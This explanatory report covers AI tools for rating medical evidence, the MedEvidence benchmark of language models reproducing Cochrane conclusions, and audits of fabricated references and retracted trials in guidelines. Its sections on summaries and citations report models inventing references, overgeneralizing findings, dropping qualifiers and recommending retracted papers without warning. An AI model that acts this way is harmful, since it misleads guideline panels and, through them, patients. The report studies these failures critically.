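Šuster and colleagues trained a machine-learning model, EvidenceGRADEr, on ratings from 2,252 Cochrane reviews. It was fairly good at predicting whether reviewers had lowered the certainty for risk of bias (an F1 score of 0.78) or imprecision (0.75). Its scores for inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias were only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because reviewers cite these reasons much less often, which left the model fewer examples to learn from. Its F1 score for the overall four-level rating was 0.5. Some of the text it could use, such as the authors' conclusions, would not yet exist for a team that wanted help rating the evidence before writing up the review.

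This model is now mainly of historical interest, but we can still learn from its weaknesses. A system trained on past ratings also learns the raters' habits. If Cochrane reviewers tended to overlook indirectness, a model could match their ratings perfectly and still fail to account for it.

*Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026), a scoping review of research up to February 2025, found 12 tools for appraising various kinds of evidence. Half were still experimental and needed human oversight.

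### Why accurate parts can give a wrong total

URSE, an open-source program from 2025, shows how quickly small errors add up. According to *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025), its overall rating agreed with that of human evaluators for 63.2% of 115 Cochrane reviews, with a kappa of 0.44. Its accuracy on the individual items was much higher:

| Item | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of participants (for imprecision) | 97% |
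| Risk of bias | 73% |
| I² (for inconsistency) | 90% |
| Methodological quality of the review | 98% |

If errors on the four items were independent and any error changed the final rating, the program would be right 0.97 × 0.73 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 62% of the time. This is very close to the actual figure, but partly by luck, since two errors can cancel out and some don't affect the rating. The same calculation shows why high accuracy in single domains is not enough. A tool that was 90% accurate in each of GRADE's five domains would get all five right only 59% of the time, and at 95% it would do so 77% of the time.

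A GRADE rating could still be wrong even with a perfect score on these items, because the items are narrower than GRADE's domains. The number of participants is only part of imprecision, and I² is only part of inconsistency. In the worked example, a program that used only the number of participants would give all four panels the same answer. The fourth item, the quality of the review itself, is not one of GRADE's reasons for lowering certainty. URSE's developers describe the method as an adaptation of GRADE and conclude that full automation is not appropriate.

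Rules do much better when people supply the judgements. Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *Paper 1*, used decision rules for three domains in two living network meta-analyses, which *Paper 2* identifies as reviews of rheumatoid arthritis treatments. People rated each study's indirectness, and the rules combined those ratings with risk-of-bias ratings and measures of heterogeneity to suggest ratings. Two reviewers then confirmed or changed each suggestion. Across 374 direct comparisons, the reviewers' consensus matched the suggestion every time for comparisons with only one study, and 96% of the time for those with more.

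These figures need careful interpretation. In 292 of the 374 comparisons, the evidence came from only one study, so inconsistency could not arise. The reviewers also saw the suggested rating before deciding, and people tend to accept a machine's answer. In *Paper 2*, on indirect comparisons, Kamso and colleagues report that the reviewers accepted all 1,447 automated ratings for imprecision. This could mean that the rule was good or that the reviewers had stopped looking closely. A fairer test would have some reviewers rate the evidence before seeing the suggestion.

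The reviewers did reject one of the rules. An indirect comparison of drugs A and B through placebo is fair only if the trials of A and the trials of B are similar enough, for example in the patients they enrolled. The rule assessed similarity from the two direct comparisons that contributed most to each result. The reviewers disagreed with it when those two together contributed little, for instance less than 50%, as happened for 38% of the estimates. Their objection is some evidence that they were still checking. It also suggests that a tool should warn users when a case falls outside the conditions its rule was written for.

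### Who should make the judgement

GRADErater's developers want official rules that any team can use, with people overseeing the result. Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's originators, expects people to do considerably more. In *GRADE Meets AI* (2026), he describes his group's work on an AI instrument for Core GRADE. The reviewer must specify, among other things,

- the original question;
- the source of the baseline risk;
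- the threshold for every outcome;
- the statistical model;
- when high-risk trials count as dominating the evidence;
- which subgroups to analyse, and which one the reviewer expects to benefit more.

The AI must justify its key decisions so that a person can check them. Guyatt thinks that moving from evidence to a recommendation, which involves values, costs, feasibility and equity, is well beyond current AI, though he accepts that this may change.

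Both projects provide for human oversight. Their main practical difference may be over who can use such a tool safely. Llewellyn and colleagues thought SAQAT might be most useful to less experienced reviewers, and ease of use is one of GRADErater's principles. Guyatt thinks success will require major input from someone with a deep understanding of GRADE. The threshold example partly supports his view. A beginner can type "10" into a box, but needs to understand why the number matters and whether 25 would have been just as defensible. But many review teams have no GRADE expert, and they are better off with a tool that prompts them for a threshold than never considering one.

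Experts also disagree with each other, which is a strong objection to treating their judgement as the standard. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, had 13 assessors rate four network meta-analyses. Agreement between assessors using GRADE, measured with Gwet's AC, ranged from 0.49 to 0.70. With CINeMA, a rival method, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.02, with the lowest value for the largest and most complex network. The median time to rate a network with GRADE ranged from 160 to 481 minutes. If people can spend eight hours on a network and still disagree, a tool that matches one of them 63% of the time may not be performing badly.

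Some of the disagreement arises because teams write their own rules, as in three reviews that all describe their method as GRADE. *Effects of rehabilitation and behavior change interventions on physical capacity*, a recent review of recovery after back surgery, lowered the certainty when I² exceeded 50% or when there were fewer than 400 participants, and did not assess indirectness or publication bias. *Effects of plyometric training on strength, explosive performance, and agility* treated an I² above 25% as possible inconsistency and above 75% as substantial inconsistency. *Does resistance training alone or in combination with aerobic training* gave as its example of imprecision an interval that includes the possibility of no effect. By that standard, the interval from 38 to 3 fewer events would not count as imprecise. The back-surgery review also lowered the certainty if a recommendation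 would differ between the two ends of the interval, and by that standard the same interval could well count as imprecise.

An official set of rules would remove much of this variation, which is probably the best argument for GRADErater, but human inconsistency does not show that the tool's answer is right. Some of the disagreement is also legitimate. If one assessor rates the worked example "high" and another "moderate", an agreement statistic counts this as an error by at least one of them, but they may have had different thresholds in mind. A tool that asked each assessor for a threshold would show this difference, while one that made everyone use the same threshold would remove the disagreement without resolving it.

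### What to record

A one-word rating preserves none of this. When Šuster and colleagues tried to collect the reasons behind Cochrane's ratings, they could extract the ratings easily, but the reasons were in footnotes, in varying terms, and sometimes missing. They discarded cases in which the reasons they found did not add up to the rating, although they attribute most of these mismatches to their own extraction software.

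A useful record for the worked example would include the baseline risk of 100 per 1,000 and its source. It would also include the threshold of 10 fewer events, who chose it and why, and whether they chose it before seeing the results, since a panel that sets the threshold afterwards can pick one that produces the rating it wants. The record would include the interval, the version of the rule, the tool's suggested rating and the reviewers' own, with a reason if they differed. For indirectness, it would list the differences between the trials' patients and the guideline's, with the reviewers' reasons for thinking each would or would not change the effect. It would also help to note close calls, such as the fact that the reviewers would not have lowered the certainty if the threshold had been 2 fewer events.

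Such a record is particularly useful in a living guideline. Suppose a new trial narrows the interval to between 29 and 11 fewer events. The certainty rises from moderate to high, and the record shows that the new evidence is the reason. If the rating rises because a new panel has lowered the threshold to 2, readers should know that the evidence has not changed. The Working Group also intends to keep refining GRADErater, so a rating could change because the rule has changed. A team with the old inputs and the rule version on file can check for this by running both versions on the same data.

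If GRADErater gains generative features, they could help fill in this record by finding baseline risks, listing mismatches between patients and drafting explanations. Someone would need to check the drafts against what the reviewers decided, because a language model can write a plausible reason for any rating, even a reason that nobody on the panel had in mind.

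## MedEvidence: whether models reach the conclusions of expert reviews

A review team can find every trial and extract the right numbers but still draw the wrong conclusion. MedEvidence, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers), tests this last step separately. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) gave language models the studies that Cochrane reviewers had used. The best model reached the same conclusion as the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions.

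### From a review to a question

Three annotators with graduate training read the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published between January 2014 and April 2024. When a review compared two treatments on some outcome, they turned its conclusion into a question of a fixed form, asking whether the outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with the other. A model has to pick one of five answers:

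- higher;
- lower;
- no difference;
- uncertain effect, if the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a firm conclusion;
- insufficient data, if the studies did not provide enough data to analyse.

The annotators kept a question only if the available articles gave numerical results for studies with at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis. This left 284 questions from 100 reviews, drawing on 329 articles, 114 with full text and the rest with only the abstract. Real guideline questions are often harder than the ones in MedEvidence. The team left out reviews with more than 12 included references, so the semaglutide review, with its 18 trials, would have been too large.

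An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the review's, and an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. The overall scores of models that saw no worked examples are all multiples of 0.4%, which suggests the team scored 250 of the 284 questions.

### Scores for models and clinicians

The team tested 25 models, the newest released in August 2025. DeepSeek V3 scored 62.4% (95% confidence interval 56% to 68%) and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Without the articles, DeepSeek V3 scored only 32.4%, so it was mostly using the evidence rather than recalling the reviews. Memory can help more with widely cited reviews. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-4o-mini answered about half of the questions correctly when the review had fewer than 10 citations, and almost 80% when it had more than 100.

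The May 2025 preprint by Polzak and colleagues had no human baseline. For the final paper, they asked three outside clinicians to answer 20 questions each from the same material. The clinicians took about 10 minutes per question and averaged 71.7%, with individual scores from 65% to 75%. That is 43 correct answers out of 60, with a confidence interval of about 60% to just over 80%, so their lead over DeepSeek V3 could be due to chance. At least one clinician answered each question correctly, which is a stronger sign of a real gap, because the benchmark has 53 questions that no model answered correctly and a random 20 would almost certainly include some of them.

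Within a model family, accuracy rose substantially from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but increased little beyond that. Models that reason at length before answering were generally no more accurate than those that don't.

Medical fine-tuning, which is further training on medical material, did not help and usually lowered the score. But much of this seems to be a problem with long inputs and answer formats, as the results for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical model, suggest:

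| Model | Questions with abstracts only | Full texts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 46% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 52% | 67% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | 60% | 3% | 4% |

The medical model did nearly as well as the leading models when it could read only abstracts. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by having Google's Gemma and its medical version, MedGemma, write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses. MedGemma scored 2.17 out of 5 from memory and Gemma scored 1.77. Given the right abstracts, they scored 2.72 and 2.58, so the medical training added little once the evidence was available.

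Each column of the table contains different questions, so the table can't show whether full text helps. When Polzak and colleagues replaced all the full texts with abstracts, the weakest models improved, but the best ones usually did worse. DeepSeek R1, for instance, scored 4.8 points higher with full text. Shuffling the order of the studies lowered the scores of all five models tested by 1.2 to 5.2 points, which the team considers within the range of chance.

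Instructions had larger and less predictable effects. Telling DeepSeek V3 to note each study's design and population and to grade its evidence, as a Cochrane reviewer might, lowered its score by nearly 20 points. Three worked examples raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 44.8% to 63.2%, slightly above DeepSeek V3's score without examples. Maverick had often failed to answer in the required format, which partly explains its low first score.

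### How models misweight genuine studies

Every model did poorly on questions whose correct answer was "uncertain effect", and the models often chose "no difference" instead. One such question was whether, in schools during the covid-19 pandemic, daily testing of people who had been in contact with a case led to more or fewer infections than ten days of isolation. The only source was the full text of one trial. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" because the infection rate with daily testing was 0.96 times the rate with isolation (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.22).

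The reviewers called the effect uncertain. The interval ranges from 25% fewer infections to 22% more, and test data for staff were missing from about a fifth of the schools. DeepSeek V3 mentioned neither problem. It also used the result for infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections. A panel could easily take its answer as evidence that schools can safely drop isolation, although the trial did not settle this.

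In another case, DeepSeek V3 relied on the trial article's own comparison when asked whether methylphenidate reduces fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. The article reported a significant improvement from baseline with the drug and a smaller, non-significant one with placebo, and the model concluded that the drug works. The Cochrane reviewers compared the two improvements directly and found no difference.

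Both can be true. Suppose fatigue in a trial falls by 6 points with the drug and 4 with placebo, each with a standard error of 2.5. The first change is significant (6 / 2.5 = 2.4, above the usual cut-off of 1.96) and the second is not (4 / 2.5 = 1.6). But the difference between them is only 2 points, with a standard error of 3.5, which is far from significant (2 / 3.5 ≈ 0.6).

Models can also give real evidence too little weight. Three trials compared continuous chest compressions by untrained bystanders with compressions interrupted for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival, so a model answered "no difference". However, the pooled results showed better survival with continuous compressions, with a relative risk of 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). If the three trials had been equally large and had all found the same effect, each one's interval would have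 run from about 0.88 to 1.66. The model treated imprecise results that pointed towards a benefit as findings of no benefit. Meta-analysis exists largely to prevent this mistake, which a model can easily make if it writes a conclusion from the articles without calculating anything.

Models can also give small trials too much weight. DeepSeek R1 concluded that doxepin reduces fatigue based on a p-value of 0.02 from a trial that the reviewers had set aside because it had only 12 patients.

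Polzak and colleagues attribute such errors to a general lack of scepticism. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study on its own supported the review's answer, and 41% of the time when none did. This comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 also classified what each study supported. For questions with only one study, the team in effect asked the model the same thing twice.

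*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It replaced the treatments in 203 MedEvidence questions and the accompanying trial reports with substitutes that included made-up words, household objects and poisons. Nine models mostly accepted the altered trials. Even when they were told to be sceptical, no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers rose by more than 13 percentage points. Sticking to the trials is partly right, since a reviewer shouldn't overrule them on a hunch, but a human reviewer would suspect a report that mustard gas had outperformed a standard drug.

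### Results with newer models

No full rerun of MedEvidence on 2026 models appears to have been published. The closest test is SciConBench, in which models also have to find the studies themselves. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) gave models 268 questions from recent Cochrane reviews and blocked access to the reviews. They split each answer into single statements and calculated an F1 score from the share of those statements that the review supported and the share of the review's conclusions that the answer covered. The best system in the main test scored 0.337, and OpenAI's later gpt-6.1-sol scored 0.411.

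A true statement that the review doesn't support also lowers the F1 score, so an F1 of 0.411 doesn't mean that 59% of the model's statements were false. More worryingly, 45% to 84% of the conclusions in the main test, depending on the system, contradicted the review at least once. In 18 of the 20 logs it examined, the team found failures of synthesis, such as overstating very uncertain evidence. It found failures to find or choose good sources in only 6. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, contradicted the review in about half of its answers, even though the team had not blocked its access to the reviews.

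*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 86 published meta-analyses. The models matched the direction of the published conclusion (positive, negative or mixed) in only 51% to 62% of cases. They worked mostly from titles and abstracts and had to pick the relevant studies from up to 200 candidates.

Newer models do much better with one paper at a time. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts at extracting and appraising evidence from single papers on microbes and cancer. The models still needed to improve at criticizing methods and spotting contradictions, and a review's conclusion depends on both.

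### When the published answer is debatable

As with risk-of-bias ratings, a model that disagrees with the published answer may still be right. MedEvidence supplies the studies, which rules out a different search as the cause, but the model may have made a different and defensible judgement.

One question compares closing a small hole in the heart with drug treatment for preventing strokes. None of the three trials found a significant difference in its intention-to-treat analysis, though one came close (p = 0.08) and found a benefit in its per-protocol analysis. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect". The answer marked correct was "no difference", and the team commented that the model overthought the question. They are right that reviewers normally rely on intention-to-treat results, but a p-value of 0.08 is not evidence that two treatments are equally good, and many GRADE assessors would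 probably prefer the model's answer.

The answer key is open to such disputes because the annotators recorded "no difference" whenever a review reported no significant difference. The other two cautious answers are also hard to tell apart. The key gives "insufficient data" for the doxepin trial of 12 patients and "uncertain effect" for a trial of 87 infants with two cases of a bowel disease. A model that called the doxepin result uncertain would have been marked wrong, although a panel would hardly notice the difference. Exact matching penalizes that answer as much as calling the drug effective, which would be a serious error.

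Blinded adjudication by experts could separate errors from reasonable disagreements. Experts who had not worked on the review would receive the trials and two conclusions, the model's and the review's, unlabelled and in random order. They would judge how well the evidence supports each conclusion, and could accept both or neither. They should also see some questions on which the model and the review agree, because both can be wrong. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) describes part of this design, in which assessors score the anonymized, shuffled outputs of four AI systems.

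Having experts check whether the reviews are right would be slow, and the experts would not always agree. Jung and colleagues had two doctors judge whether Cochrane reviews supported particular statements, with a third settling disputes. The two agreed 69% of the time, and each statement took about six minutes. Deciding whether a review is right should be harder than comparing a statement with it.

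### Correct citations in a misleading summary

Guideline panels usually read prose, where a model can overstate a result in more ways than when it chooses among five fixed answers. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether ten models kept the limits of the original claims when summarizing abstracts and articles. For example, if a trial found that a drug helped adults under 65 for six months, "the drug is effective" would be an overgeneralization.

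The study covered about 4,900 summaries. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* puts the rate of inaccurate conclusions at up to 73%. According to Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, some models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralize as human ones. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that models asked for accuracy were twice as likely to overgeneralize as those asked for a simple summary. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the study came out in April 2025, and the trend may not have continued.

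Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" may be good enough for a newspaper reader, but a guideline panel also needs to know the limits of the result to decide whether it applies to its patients.

Checking the citations won't restore qualifiers that a model has dropped. In the covid-19 example, DeepSeek V3 correctly limited the result to symptomatic infections in its reasoning, but its answer applied the same numbers to infections in general. The trial was real and had not been retracted, and the ratio and interval were correct. A panel member who looked up the numbers would find them in the article and might well check no further.

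Readers also can't tell from a list of correct citations which studies are missing. When Xie, Su and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the studies that belonged in each meta-analysis, its reports listed 48% of them on average. Every study listed was one that the reviewers had included, so a check of the citations would have found no errors. To notice the omissions, a panel needs the full list of included studies beside the summary, with the outcome each one measured, its weight and the pooled result.

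## The Lancet audit of fabricated citations, and retracted trials in guidelines

Checking a summary's citations assumes that the cited papers exist and report real research. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in The Lancet of the references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found 4,046 references to papers that do not exist, or about one in 24,000 of the references they verified. The rate has risen steeply since 2023. Retracted trials are an older problem, and their effect on guidelines is much better documented.

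### Invented references and false trials

It helps to separate three situations:

- a language model drafting a review or guideline invents a reference;
- a real paper cites references that do not exist;
- a real paper reports a trial that is false, or that a journal has since retracted.

An invented reference cannot easily get into a meta-analysis, because reviewers take each group's size and results from the full report, and an invented study has no report. It can still get in if a team lets a model supply the numbers without the article, or copies a table from an earlier review. A guideline also cites many papers outside the meta-analysis, for instance to support a baseline risk or the smallest effect that matters to patients, and this safeguard doesn't cover them. As in the earlier GRADE example, a different threshold for the smallest important effect can change the conclusion, so an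 invented source for that threshold could mislead a panel even if every trial was genuine.

A published trial that cites invented papers in its introduction may still have sound results, and the meta-analysis uses only the results. But the invented references are a reason to look at the trial more closely.

A false trial has an identifier, a full report and tables of results, so its data can be extracted as usual. Two extractors, human or machine, will copy the same numbers and agree. The report can also describe perfect randomization and blinding, in which case the trial would get a low risk-of-bias rating.

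### How the audit worked

Topaz and colleagues used the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full biomedical articles, from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), these papers contained 125.6 million references. The team kept the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the main index of biomedical papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the next steps:

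1. For each reference, the system retrieved the record that belongs to the identifier.
2. It scored how closely that record matched the details printed in the citing paper.
3. Filters removed mismatches that were probably false alarms, such as informally abbreviated titles.
4. The system looked for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

The team counted a reference as an ordinary error if the paper turned up under another identifier, and as fabricated if no database had it.

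The 4,046 fabricated references were in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 from January to mid-February 2026, roughly a tenfold rise since 2023. The "12-fold" increase reported in the news is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025.

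Most of the affected papers (2,564, or 91%) had only one or two fabricated references. At the other extreme, 18 of the 30 references checked in a 2025 paper on urinary diversion surgery were fabricated. They fitted the paper's narrow topic and had real urologists' names and recent dates, so a peer reviewer could easily have believed them.

The system's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be false alarms. Practical Neurology notes that the team did not estimate recall, so it is unknown how many fabricated references the system missed. The team also left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, which is probably the biggest gap. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so invented references should be more common in that group. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*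 (2026) suspects that the fabricated references in the audit often got their identifiers from faulty matching software at the publisher or the archive, since few journals ask authors for these numbers.

Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, called the findings serious but told Retraction Watch that considerable detail about the method was missing. The audit team had validated its use of AI on 500 records.

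Another audit suggests the true number is much higher. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three preprint servers. Its conservative estimate was 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025 alone, about 36 times the total Topaz and colleagues found over three years. The preprints may explain part of the difference, because many are from other fields and none had to pass peer review before posting.

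### The case for and against blaming language models

LLMs are well known to invent references. Topaz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 30% to 69% of the biomedical references that models produced were fabricated. They also note that the sharpest rise in fabricated references began in mid-2024, after LLMs became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and that papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. The timing fits only loosely, since the first papers written with ChatGPT could have appeared by mid-2023, but authors also needed time to adopt the tools. Yin offers more direct evidence, having found that nonexistent references were especially common in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI-assisted writing and in fields that adopted AI quickly.

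The Lancet audit cannot establish what caused the increase in fabricated references. Besides LLMs, it mentions deliberate misconduct, changes in which journals the archive indexes, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. It found 11 papers from 2025 in one surgical journal with the same two core authors and 15 fabricated references, on subjects as far from surgery as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. But paper mills can use LLMs too, so the explanations overlap. LLMs seem the most likely cause of most of the increase, even if some authors were also dishonest.

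Gubailovsky, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), reports that Stanford researchers who tracked known weaknesses of LLMs over time found that the latest models almost never invent references. A late November headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) also suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". A model that can search can copy a reference from a record it has found instead of inventing one.

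Even a model that almost never invents references may do so too often for a guideline. If it invented one reference in 1,000, a guideline with 300 references would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one fabricated reference. Better models also won't correct papers already published with fabricated references, and publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of these at the time of the audit.

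### What happens to the affected papers

The audit found fabricated references more often in review articles (16.7 per 10,000 papers) than in other papers (10.6). Reviews tend to have longer reference lists, which would explain some of this gap even if their authors were just as careful. Many review articles are not systematic reviews. The University of Eastern Finland, one of the universities involved, states in its press release *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* that some of the fabricated citations already appear in systematic reviews that inform care, but it doesn't say how many. As of early December 2026, the team does not appear to have published a follow-up on reviews or guidelines.

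Experts disagree about how journals should handle papers with fabricated references. In a commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, and thinks a correction may be more proportionate when one or two are incidental. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, also thinks the response should depend on the role the citation plays.

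Under the stricter policy, a journal could retract a sound trial because of one invented reference in its introduction. Reviewers would then normally drop the trial from their evidence syntheses, and patients could lose the benefit of real data. But authors who did not check their references may not have checked their results either. The more lenient policy seems better for trials, provided that someone examines the data before keeping the trial in a meta-analysis.

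### Pooled results without the retracted trials

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, measured how much retracted trials had distorted published reviews. They found 1,330 retracted randomized trials in the Retraction Watch database and 847 reviews that had pooled them. They exactly reproduced 3,902 meta-analyses from these reviews, then removed the retracted trials and reran each analysis with the same methods.

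| Change after removing retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Statistical significance | 16.0% (14.2% to 17.9%) |
| Size of the effect, by more than 50% | 15.7% (13.5% to 17.9%) |
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% (6.8% to 10.1%) |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% (2.5% to 5.2%) |

The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses with 10 studies as in those with 20 or more. Results on harms also changed direction more often than results on benefits (11.6% compared with 8.0%), probably because harms are rarer and fewer trials report them. In 5% of the eligible meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial.

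Not all of these changes are due to false data. Removing even a sound trial can make a pooled result lose significance, as in the earlier example of one large trial and five small ones. Removing genuine trials of the same size for comparison would show how much of the 16% comes from the retracted data being wrong. Whatever the reason for a change, a panel still needs to know that the remaining evidence is too weak to support the conclusion.

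Xu and colleagues then looked for guidelines that had used the worst-affected reviews. They selected 68 reviews with at least one result that changed direction and either changed significance or remained significant. Evidence from these reviews appeared in 157 guideline documents, of which 89 were clinical practice guidelines and the rest were consensus statements, position statements and similar texts.

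The 157 documents did not necessarily give wrong advice. One of the reviews compared two drugs for nausea after surgery, droperidol and granisetron. With all 19 trials, the relative risk of nausea was 1.36 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.77). Removing the retracted trials left only three, and the relative risk fell to 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33). A 2014 guideline cited the review but did not use that result. It did, however, call the safety of such drugs "well established", partly because of "valid meta-analyses". The same review had pooled eight trials on whether droperidol causes dizziness, and journals later retracted all eight.

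In another review, removing one of four trials changed the difference between two fertility drugs from −0.40 to 0.20 dominant follicles, and the new result was statistically significant. A difference of 0.20 follicles is unlikely to matter to a couple trying to conceive, so the related recommendation might well stand.

The paper's figure of about three contaminated reviews per retracted trial applies only to the 312 trials that reviewers had pooled. The other 1,018, more than three quarters of the total, did not appear in any of these meta-analyses. However, the researchers may have undercounted affected guidelines, because they searched only for English-language ones and did not count those that used a retracted trial directly.

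### Retracted and paper-mill papers in guidelines

Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, a study presented at the Peer Review Congress, looked for direct citations. They compared the reference lists of 20,553 guidelines with a list of 63,047 retractions and found 487 guidelines (2.4%) that cited publications now retracted. In 179 of these, the citation came within five years after the retraction, and in 107 it came later still. (The abstract is inconsistent about which citations came before the retraction, so these two figures are less certain.)

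The team also read a sample of 42 citations that, according to their data, were made after the cited paper was retracted. Two were critical of the cited paper, but none mentioned the retraction. Most of the cited papers were used as background or to support claims and recommendations. The team could not find a retraction notice for four of the 42, so matches in a retraction database also need checking.

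Some questionable papers are never retracted. *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026) followed nearly 2,000 papers on which at least one author listed the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network as an affiliation. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes the network as an authorship-for-sale scheme. An earlier case study, *Beyond Retractions* (2026), found that the network's papers had an unusually high average of 51 citations each. McIntosh found that clinical guidelines cited 12 of the papers, policy documents 57 and patents 480.

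Twelve papers out of nearly 2,000 is only 0.6%, and a citation count doesn't show what a guideline used a paper for. Buying authorship also doesn't prove the data are false. It may be more worrying that over 90% of the 278 authors McIntosh traced continued to publish after the scheme became public in 2022, since reviewers will keep finding their work in new searches.

### Whether AI tools flag retracted papers

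In mid-2025, general AI tools were unreliable at handling retracted articles, and tools built for research were worse. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles (the 10 most cited and five recent ones). They asked each tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the retracted article, say whether it had been retracted, and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, all designed for research, did not do so for any article.

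In topic overviews, Microsoft Copilot also recommended 2 of the 15 retracted articles without a warning, and SciSpace recommended 8. Repeating a question did not always give the same result, and with Consensus the rating of the answer changed for about a quarter of the questions.

The test was small, and Labenbacher and colleagues marked it strictly, counting "heavily criticized" as wrong because it does not say that the article was retracted. Paid versions and current models may do better. But all 15 articles came from the Retraction Watch lists, so a simple program that looked up each title there would have found every one, and a review team has little reason to rely on a model's memory to identify retracted articles.

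### Which check finds what

| Check | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Look up each identifier and compare the record with the reference | Invented references | Real papers that do not support the claim; false trials |
| Compare each claim with the passage it cites | Claims that the source does not support | Studies that the summary omits or misweights; false data in the source |
| Search retraction databases for every included trial | Retracted trials | False trials that no journal has retracted |
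| Assess each trial's trustworthiness | Implausible or inconsistent trials, retracted or not | Careful fabrications |

Software that looks up a reference's identifier must also compare the title, authors and year, because an invented reference can carry another paper's identifier. A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is fabricated. Another reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article clicked the Google Scholar links for the ten references in the Lancet letter, and two returned no match. Someone should search by hand before calling a reference fake. A team can run the same check on the reference lists of the trials it includes, to find real papers that cite invented ones.

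Checking claims against their sources takes far more work. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, thinks real citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete are a bigger problem than invented ones. He told Retraction Watch that "we are far from being able to even detect them". Doctors in the SciConBench test needed six minutes per statement. At that rate, one person would need 10 hours to check 100 cited statements, and people miss some false statements even when checking. A team short of time could start with the statements that a recommendation depends on.

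Retraction searches take little effort, but their timing matters. In Xu and colleagues' study, 38.3% of the reviews were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so a search just before publication could have prevented those errors. In the other reviews, the first retraction came later. Half of the retracted trials stayed in the literature for more than 21 months, and a quarter for more than seven years. A living review should therefore check all its included trials for retractions at every update, including those that passed last time. The guideline team also needs to be told about any retraction, because a guideline that cites only the review may not list the trial in its references.

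For false trials that no journal has retracted, reviewers can use INSPECT-SR, which its developers published in The BMJ in September 2026. Cochrane's *New tool helps researchers spot problematic trials before they distort evidence* reports that it has 21 checks in four domains and that Cochrane has endorsed it for its reviews. Risk-of-bias tools mostly take a trial report at its word and ask whether the methods were good. INSPECT-SR asks whether the report can be believed. As Kirkham, in *INSPECT-SR Guidance*, lists them, the checks include

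- whether the trial has a retraction or an expression of concern;
- whether other studies by the same team raise concerns;
- whether the authors registered the trial, and when;
- whether they could plausibly have recruited so many patients;
- whether text, tables or figures are copied or manipulated.

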